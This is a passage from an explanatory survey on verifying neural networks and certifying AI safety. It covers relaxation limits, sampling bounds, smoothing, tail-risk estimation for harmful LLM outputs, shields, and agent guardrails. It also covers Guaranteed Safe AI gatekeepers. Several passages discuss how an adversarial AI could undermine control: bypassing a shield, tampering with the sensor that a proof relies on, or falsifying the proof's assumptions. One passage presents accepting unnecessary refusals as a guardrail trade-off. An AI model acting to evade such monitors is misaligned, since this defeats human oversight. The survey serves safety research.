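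There may be no algorithm for verifying networks that process sequences of any length. Bollig covers a proof that one basic question about recurrent networks, which carry information from each step to the next, is undecidable.

Verifiers avoid the exponential search where they can by replacing each ReLU with straight lines, but some true bounds cannot be proved this way, whatever lines are chosen. In the network y = h₁ + h₂ from the explanation of CROWN, each neuron's sum ranges from −2 to 2. A neuron outputs 0 when its sum is −2, and 2 when its sum is 2. Linear constraints describe a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Any such region that includes both cases must therefore also include a sum of 1 with an output of 1.5. At the input (1, 0), both sums are 1, so the constraints allow y = 3, although y is never more than 2. No method that relaxes one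 neuron at a time can prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting.

Salman and colleagues measured the effect of this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They spent over 22 years of processor time calculating the best bounds that such methods can give. These bounds barely narrowed the gap between what the methods could prove and what attacks could achieve. Baader and colleagues later proved, in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), that for some simple functions of several inputs, these methods cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes them. This may be one reason why certified training reduces accuracy so much, since it favours functions that are easy to bound.

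Splitting neurons or considering several together gets past the limit, but in the worst case this brings back the exponential search.

### Can a reported proof be wrong?

The competition accepts a "holds" answer unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox's "holds" answers are unsound, but it got credit for 204 of them under this rule. At least one of these was for a property that α,β-CROWN could not settle.

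The penalties in the results table include both false claims of proof and counterexamples that failed the check. Most of Agate's 955 penalties were probably for invalid counterexamples, because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single penalty was probably also for an invalid counterexample, because it was on a property that no tool settled. NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP and the other eight on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

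Until 2026, two contradictory answers could both be correct under the rules, because a counterexample could exceed the input limits by a small tolerance. One verifier could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input just outside the permitted range. The exact check on inputs now prevents this, but when an output is very close to the limit, the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network.

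Rounding inside the verifier can also cause a false proof. Szász and colleagues repeated a test by Zombori and colleagues (2021), who designed a network to trigger numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. Three verifiers that rely on such software, including MIPVerify, failed the test. Verifiers that used only bound propagation with branch and bound mostly passed.

Certificates would protect against both bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. For the property y ≤ 2.5, a certificate could list the four combinations of h₁ and h₂ being on or off, with a short calculation for each. When both are on, for example, y = 2x₁, and doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2. A small program can check with exact fractions that the list includes every case and that each calculation is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof, or on whether a person or an AI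 wrote the verifier. But certificates can be very large, because a hard property can need a separate calculation for each of a huge number of branches.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* by Isac and colleagues (2022) is an early example of this approach. The competition does not yet require certificates for "holds" answers, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

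Even a perfect certificate usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard (2021) attacked verification by exploiting a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds can miss the actual output even at the same precision if the computer adds the numbers in a different order. Covering every possible order would mean finding the worst one, which they suspect is itself NP-hard.

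The practical solution is to fix the order of operations, precision and rounding in the deployed system and have the verifier follow them exactly. Interval bounds are then sound for the real outputs, though the system may lose some of the speed of parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for robustness certificates.

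## What can be guaranteed by sampling when no proof can be found?

The largest network in the verification competition is much smaller than a modern language model. For systems that no verifier can handle, weaker guarantees are available that require only running the model on random inputs. Each guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%, and usually only for inputs from the same source as the test inputs.

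### Counting failures

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make it even less likely. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. The 95% refers to the method, which has at most a 5% chance of giving a bound below the true failure rate, whatever that rate is.

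If some trials fail, the 1934 Clopper–Pearson method sets an upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. One failure in 3,000 trials raises this bound to 0.16%.

These bounds are much too weak for rare disasters. A system that handles a million requests a day could satisfy the 0.1% bound and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) considers a system that answers 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. Such a system answers about 315 million requests a year, so its failure rate can be at most about 3 in a billion. To show this by sampling, a developer would need almost a billion trials without a failure, which is three years of the system's traffic.

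The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. A system might always fail on one type of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 test inputs. A test of 3,000 trials has a 74% chance of including no such request. The 0.1% bound is then correct, since the true failure rate on test inputs is 0.01%. But if a tenth of real requests are of this type, the system will fail 10% of the time, and an attacker who discovers the flaw can make it fail every time.

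### Randomized smoothing

Adding random noise to the input can give a guarantee against some attackers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any image classifier f. To classify an image, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The paper proves that small changes to the image cannot alter g's answer.

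Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies of an image, where p is more than half. An attacker then changes the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by some distance. We know how much of the old cloud f calls "cat", but not which parts, so we have to assume the worst. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change separates the "cat" side from the rest. Along the direction of the change, the noise follows a normal distribution, so this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If the attacker moves the image exactly to the boundary, half of the cloud is on each side. With any smaller change, "cat" is still the most common answer. The guaranteed radius is therefore:

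R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, one pixel value can change across its full range, or 1,000 values can each change by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per image for a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius the method can certify at σ = 0.5 is 1.9, and a million copies would raise this only to 2.2.

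The table gives their results on ImageNet. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The certificate covers g, not f, so a developer who deploys f by itself gets no guarantee. Using g means running f many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, each image took only 0.15 seconds, but the votes were too close to give an answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

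The guarantee is also weak against changes spread over the whole image. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 1.16 allows each to change by only 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003, which is less than one step on the scale of 0 to 255. Cohen and colleagues show that no proof can guarantee a larger radius if all we know about f is how often it gives each answer. They point out that larger images can withstand more noise. If an image has twice the width and height, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. But the square root of the number of pixels also doubles, so the guaranteed change per pixel stays the same.

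Applying smoothing to language models takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies the detection of harmful prompts when an attacker alters part of the text or adds a suffix. It uses a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and all the experiments together took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence on its own, so if the errors are independent, there could be a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong.

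### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a model return a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list includes the right one. It needs some labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Suppose there are 99 of them and the goal is 90% coverage:

1. For each example, calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
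2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, list every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The proof assumes that the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The score of the new input's correct answer is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score is within the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The 90% guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model needs long lists to meet it.

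The 90% is an average over patients. If a tenth of them have a rare disease, a diagnostic tool could reach 90% coverage by including the right answer for everyone else and never for them. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of examples, and with one particular set of 99, the true coverage could easily be 87% or 93%. Exchangeability fails if the patients change over time or if an attacker chooses the inputs.

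A generalisation called conformal risk control limits other kinds of average error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies it to language models that may decline to answer. Calibration can tell a model when to decline, but does not make its answers more accurate. On a set of open-ended questions with an error rate of 80%, the method could not certify an error limit of 20%. On producing JSON data, a task with almost no errors, it certified the output without the model declining anything. A 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% at finding names in text could meet a limit of 25%.

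### Certifying language models over many prompts

To apply binomial bounds to a language model, a developer has to define a distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. One example starts with a graph of harmful questions, in which lines connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and the model fails if it gives a harmful response at any point. The program generates many independent conversations, counts the failures and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of failure.

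In one test, Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, had to advise a self-driving car on right turns in the rain. Sampling certified, with high confidence, that its responses were safe at most 10% of the time. Such certificates can be used to identify bad models as well as good ones.

Language models choose their words at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response once and a harmful one the next time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability of an acceptable response without sampling. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER explores the most probable responses first and checks each completed one. If acceptable responses account for 60% of the probability so far, violations for 15% and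 unfinished responses for 25%, then the true probability of an acceptable response is between 60% and 85%.

They call a prompt risky if this probability is below 90%, so the prompt in the example is already certain to be risky. They tested five models on 300 prompts per task, combining requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. Some prompts were still undecided at the end:

| Model | Parameters | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
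|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The 300 prompts were a random sample, so a binomial bound extends the result to the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 14% of the toxicity prompts are risky for Qwen3-4B, compared with at least 83% for each of the three worst models. On a third task, a prompt was risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection, and at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each model.

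These models are far larger than any in the verification competition, but the responses were very short, at most 16 or 32 tokens. The number of possible responses grows rapidly with length. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service.

All these results rely on a program that decides which responses are acceptable. For toxicity, this program was another neural network, and its mistakes carry over into the certificate. Developers can bound such a program's error rate by comparing its decisions with correct labels, but they often try many versions and keep the one that scores best, which may have done so by chance. If they test 20 versions and each bound has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong.

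*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a bound that holds for all the candidate judges at once, so developers can choose one after seeing the results. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that a judge misses, using examples that played no part in writing its instructions. Both bounds assume that future inputs resemble the sample, so a new kind of attack could still get through.

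### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Counting also gives no useful lower bound when failures are too rare to appear in the sample. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three terms. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 12 responses, sampling found no harmful responses and showed only that the probability of one was between 0 and 26%. With the same budget, they then searched the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and added up their probabilities. This proved that the model can give a harmful response, with a probability of at least 2 in 100 trillion, but the probability could still be as high as 26%.

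Importance sampling gives an estimate instead of a proven bound. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version of it gives the same response once in 10. If we took 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the response. In 500 samples, the altered version will produce it about 50 times. Each of these counts as a thousandth, because the response is 1,000 times less likely in the original. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

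Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the altered version by adding numbers to the model's internal calculations that make it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, to see how much a single response can miss:

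| Model | Harmful when always choosing the likeliest token | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Still, the results show that sampling one response per request is a poor test. Testing only one wording of a request is also inadequate. Rephrasing a request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about 1 in a million to 19%.

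A request's wording strongly affects the probability of a harmful output, so the highest probability among 90,000 requests is likely to be much higher than among 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this maximum from a small test. They measure the probability for each test request, take the ten highest, and extrapolate the trend to a larger number of requests. On versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, they used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution.

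Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to find prompts that cause extremely long responses. They might start with 100 random prompts, keep the ten with the longest responses, create variations of these whose responses are at least as long, and then repeat the process. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the final set reach the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 runs and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internal calculations. But the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the results are useful for comparing models, not for predicting how often real users will see the problem.

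Importance sampling can fail completely if nobody can find an input, such as a secret password, that causes the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method that doesn't need such an input. They recorded the internal values of small transformers on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. They combined every first part with every second part, which gave over 4 billion artificial cases, and counted how many would produce the rare output. They knew the true probabilities, between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, from 4 billion real runs. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

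It also assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the method tends to overestimate rare events, probably because this assumption is false. On the same kind of small transformers, the paper applied the step-by-step approach to the internal values instead, which often gave more accurate estimates. When underestimates were penalised heavily, however, the older method could do better, because its errors were usually overestimates.

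## What can be proved about an AI system acting in the physical world?

A proof about a neural network usually covers a single calculation. But a drone's controller makes many decisions a second, and each one changes what the drone's sensors read next. A proof about the drone therefore has to cover the whole loop, including the controller, the physics and disturbances such as wind. Errors that are harmless in one step can build up over many and cause a crash.

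### An invariant

Suppose a drone has to fly along a straight line, and x is its distance from the line in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step the controller makes a correction u, and the wind pushes the drone sideways by w, which is at most 0.4 m in either direction:

next x = x + u + w

A simple controller corrects half the error, so u = −0.5x and:

next x = 0.5x + w

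If the drone starts within 0.8 m of the line, it always stays within 0.8 m of it. When x is between −0.8 and 0.8, 0.5x is between −0.4 and 0.4. The wind adds at most 0.4 in either direction, so the next x is also between −0.8 and 0.8. The same argument applies to every later step. A set that a system can never leave, such as this band, is called an invariant.

This short proof covers every possible sequence of gusts for an unlimited time. No narrower band would work, because in a constant wind of 0.4, a drone that starts on the line moves to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 m, and keeps approaching 0.8 m.

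A neural network can replace the simple controller if a verifier proves enough about it. Suppose the verifier proves that, for every x from −1 to 1, the network's correction is within 0.1 m of −0.5x. The next x is then at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 in absolute value, so a band of 1 m is an invariant. The proof that Vehicle's car stays on the road in a crosswind also combines a property of the network with an argument about the physics.

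### Reachable sets

People can rarely find an invariant by hand for a system with a dozen variables. Many tools instead calculate reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. If the drone starts within 0.1 m of the line, it is within 0.45 m after one step, 0.63 m after two and 0.71 m after three. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the drone is safe for three steps, but might not be afterwards.

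For complicated systems, the calculated sets are too large, like interval bounds on a deep network, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a tool tracks the ranges of x and u but not the fact that u always pushes the drone back towards the line. Its bands must then cover the case of a drone on the far right that steers further right. The bands are 0.55, 1.23 and 2.24 m and keep growing, although the real drone never goes beyond 0.8 m.

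Taylor models reduce this problem. They describe each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Because x and u are both formulas in the same variables, their effects can cancel, as in CROWN. Tools can also split the set of starting states, just as verifiers split a network's inputs. The physical system keeps moving between the controller's decisions, so the tool has to bound that motion too.

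### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function can prove safety for an unlimited time without calculating reachable sets. It gives every state a number B, and it has to meet three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state
- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state
- whenever B is at most 0, it is still at most 0 after the next step, whatever the disturbance

Suppose the drone starts within 0.8 m of the line and there are walls 1 m from it on both sides. The function B = |x| − 0.8 meets all three conditions, so the drone never hits a wall. In continuous time, the third condition holds if B never increases along any path.

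Engineers usually want to prove that a system reaches its target as well as that it stays safe, because a drone can stay safe by never taking off. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system gets there. If V and the motion are continuous, this proves that a system starting close enough to the target will approach it. In calm air, the drone's next x is 0.5x, so V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

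The last condition fails in wind, because a gust can push a drone off the line and raise V from 0 to 0.16. A weaker result still holds. A drone that starts outside the 0.8 m band at least halves its distance from the band at every step.

Researchers can train a second neural network to act as B or V when they cannot find a suitable formula. They adjust it until it meets the conditions at a sample of states, and a verifier then searches all states for a violation. If the network had learned B = |x| − 0.7, for example, the verifier could find that a gust of 0.4 moves the drone from 0.7 to 0.75 m, where B is positive. The researchers then add this counterexample to the training data and retrain the network. Once the verifier proves that the conditions hold everywhere, the result doesn't depend on trusting the training process, but it still depends on the equations of motion being accurate.

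### Shields

A shield checks each action just before it happens and replaces it if it could be unsafe. The drone's shield can allow a correction u if x + u is within 0.4 m of the line, because no gust can then push the drone beyond 0.8 m. Otherwise, it uses the simple correction, −0.5x. At x = 0.6, it would allow a move of 0.6 m back to the line. If the AI tried to move the drone 0.1 m further out, the shield would instead move it 0.3 m back towards the line.

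This proof holds for any AI that proposes the corrections, even a huge network or a malicious one. It requires that a safe action is always available, that the shield measures x correctly, and that the AI cannot bypass the shield.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) applies the same kind of induction to software agents. A monitor allows an action only if a solver shows that the system will still satisfy its safety rules. If the monitor blocks an action, the system stays in its current state, which is already safe. The proof assumes that every action goes through the monitor and that the formal description of each action matches what the agent intends to do.

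Blocking an action is a much better fallback for software than for a car, because a car travelling at 100 km/h keeps moving if nobody steers it. A shield for a physical system therefore needs a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state.

Shields may also block harmless actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail for arbitrary programs can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting some unnecessary refusals and allowing only programs built to be easy to verify.

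### The 2026 competition on neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous physics. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural network controllers. The four tools that took part were CORA, CROWN-Reach (which extends α,β-CROWN), immrax and JuliaReach. There were 12 benchmarks, some with several cases. On ten of them, at least one tool settled every case with a proof or a counterexample. The table shows a selection.

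| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front brakes | all four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | reach a set height and stay there, over 5 s | two tools proved it |
| Robot with standard training | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | two tools proved it |
| Robot with robust training | the same | all four tools proved it |
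| Airplane | stay within limits on sideways drift and rotation for 2 s | three tools disproved it |
| Pole balanced on a cart | be steady after 8 s and stay so for 2 s | one tool proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | stay under a speed limit for 40 s | no tool settled it |

The training method greatly affected how long the robot's controller took to verify. Two controllers of the same size were tested, a standard one trained on single points and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one.

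The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over many steps. CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting variables was limited to 40% of its intended range, which left less than 3% of the original set by volume.

The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the docking target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the proof to this nonlinear requirement. The margin is also small. At the closest starting position, the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a small overestimate of the speed makes the proof fail. JuliaReach could prove the requirement once the range of starting velocities was halved in both directions.

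These controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, which are quantities such as position and speed, not camera images. The tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

The physics is also simplified. The airplane's mass and gravity are both set to 1, and its equations do not model aerodynamic forces separately from the controls. A small change in the assumptions can reverse a result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time, assuming that it acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously, found a violation. Both results can be correct because they are about different models. An engineer still has to find out which model matches the real machine.

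### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to much more capable AI systems. The 17 authors include several researchers who had already made similar proposals. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
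- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

In the drone example, the world model is the equation for the next x, together with the limit on the wind. The specification is that the drone never hits a wall. Without a world model, a specification can restrict only the AI's outputs, not their consequences.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the framework's wide range of methods by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They use three separate scales, so Level 4 on one does not correspond to Level 4 on another.

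| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against models made by people | ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for a few simple properties | randomised tests built from templates |
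| 4 | models proved consistent with the laws of physics | logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | an automated search for failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | parts that AI writes and people audit | a search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
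| 7 | | everything people might want in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only Levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale sufficient for strong guarantees. The one-line proof about the drone would be at Level 10. Xie and colleagues' method, which uses a second network to define a stop sign, fits Level 4 of the specification scale.

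The AI can remain a black box. In a gatekeeper system, the AI proposes an action or a plan, which is carried out only if the verifier approves it. A gatekeeper is a shield with a more general world model. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) launched a programme under Dalrymple to build a gatekeeper for uses such as balancing electricity grids, though ARIA has since changed its approach.

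Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will often be easier to understand than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But they leave open which is easier to understand in any particular field. An alternative is to extract an understandable program from the AI and verify that program directly.

Like Seshia and colleagues, they recommend checking the assumptions at run time and having a trustworthy backup system. Developers can also approve an AI for a limited period, so verification only has to cover what could happen before the next review.

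### Can a world model be accurate enough?

A proof is about symbols, and someone has to show that the symbols match the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check covered design errors, but not a faulty transistor, a parachute failure or a gust of wind.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI have not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the effort on identifying what could go wrong. He also thinks modern AI models have far too many weights to verify, but a gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking only the outputs.

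Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over relying on a developer's unstated belief that tests resemble actual use, but an explicit assumption can still be false. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that even a system that predicts well can still make unsafe decisions because of errors in its observations, memory, planning or execution.

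A model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, Dalrymple and colleagues say we should believe that it is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts ten times a second and an ε of one in a million, the formula gives 96.5% for an hour but only 42% for a day. The controller might do much better, but the formula cannot guarantee it. Establishing such a small ε by testing would take about 3 million trials without an error.

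Another way to handle uncertainty is to list everything that could happen, without assigning probabilities, and prove safety in every case. The drone's proof treats wind this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict with an understandable model. As with the assumed braking limit for cars, a wider range of possibilities requires more room. If gusts could move the drone by 0.6 m, the simple controller would need a band of 1.2 m and might hit the walls at 1 m. If they could move it by more than 1 m, even a perfect controller might hit a wall, so the verifier could not approve any flight.

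Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out plans that threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in a form that nobody can audit.

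### DNA synthesis as a test case

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety, to stop terrorists from making a deadly virus. In a similar example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI verifies that the risk of a DNA sequence being used for harm is below a set limit. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

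Nobody has a model that could support such a proof for new sequences in general. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an extremely simple bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of more complex cells, and an infection can last for weeks or years. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists still do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

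The drone's proof covers infinitely many flights without simulating any of them, because one simple quantity stays within limits under the drone's equations. But nobody has found a comparable quantity that separates harmless DNA from harmful DNA.

Other useful properties can be proved without any biology. A machine could be built to reject any sequence on a list of known pathogens, or to accept only sequences with a regulator's digital signature. A proof of either property would be about text and cryptography. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier near-term goals. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for any secure hardware that checks a rule before it acts. The people who write the list or sign the sequences would still have to make the biological judgements, and they might overlook a dangerous variant without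 making the proof invalid.

The machine also has to match the design in the proof. A buyer who has checked the proof on a laptop still has no easy way to check that every chip in the machine is what the manufacturer says it is. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. These would make an attack harder, but someone would still have to inspect how the machines and sensors are made.

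### Which claims hold up?

Tegmark and Omohundro go much further than the 2024 framework. They call their approach the only one that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). If a guarantee means a proof, this is true almost by definition, but it gives no reason to think such a proof is achievable. They also say that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them. This is reasonable for many digital systems and some physical ones, but they give no example of anyone doing it for a social system.

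They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. This is correct as long as the proof's assumptions hold, but an intelligent adversary would try to make them false. An AI cannot make 0.5x + w exceed 0.8 if x and w stay within their limits, but it might choose to fly in a storm or interfere with the sensor that measures x. Defenders can therefore use a proof to identify what they need to protect, but they still have to protect it themselves.

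Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the most powerful verified systems will generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into code with a proof attached. Tegmark gives a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as a Python program, and proved that the program correctly adds numbers of any size. But people already knew an algorithm for addition, whereas nobody has a comparable program for recognising a pedestrian. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

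The 2024 framework does not depend on this, because it allows the AI to remain a neural network. It also allows limits on the probability of harm in place of absolute proofs. Its supporters recommend combining it with testing and other safety methods, and they expect partial successes, such as secure logins and verified sensors, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

Its central claim is sound. A guarantee about a system's effects needs a world model, a specification and a way to check one against the other. The competition shows that this approach already works for small controllers with known equations. A gatekeeper could extend it to a much larger AI if the AI's actions affect only a well-understood system. An electricity grid is a plausible candidate, because engineers have equations for how power flows and know how much each line can carry. A chatbot is a much harder case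 because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether its advice causes harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, including what the recipient does next.

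## What is a self-explainable algorithm?

A self-explainable algorithm computes its output through its explanation, so the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. A person may therefore be able to judge those reasons even when nobody can write the specification that a proof needs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical test: the parts that people can interpret must lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them directly changes the output.

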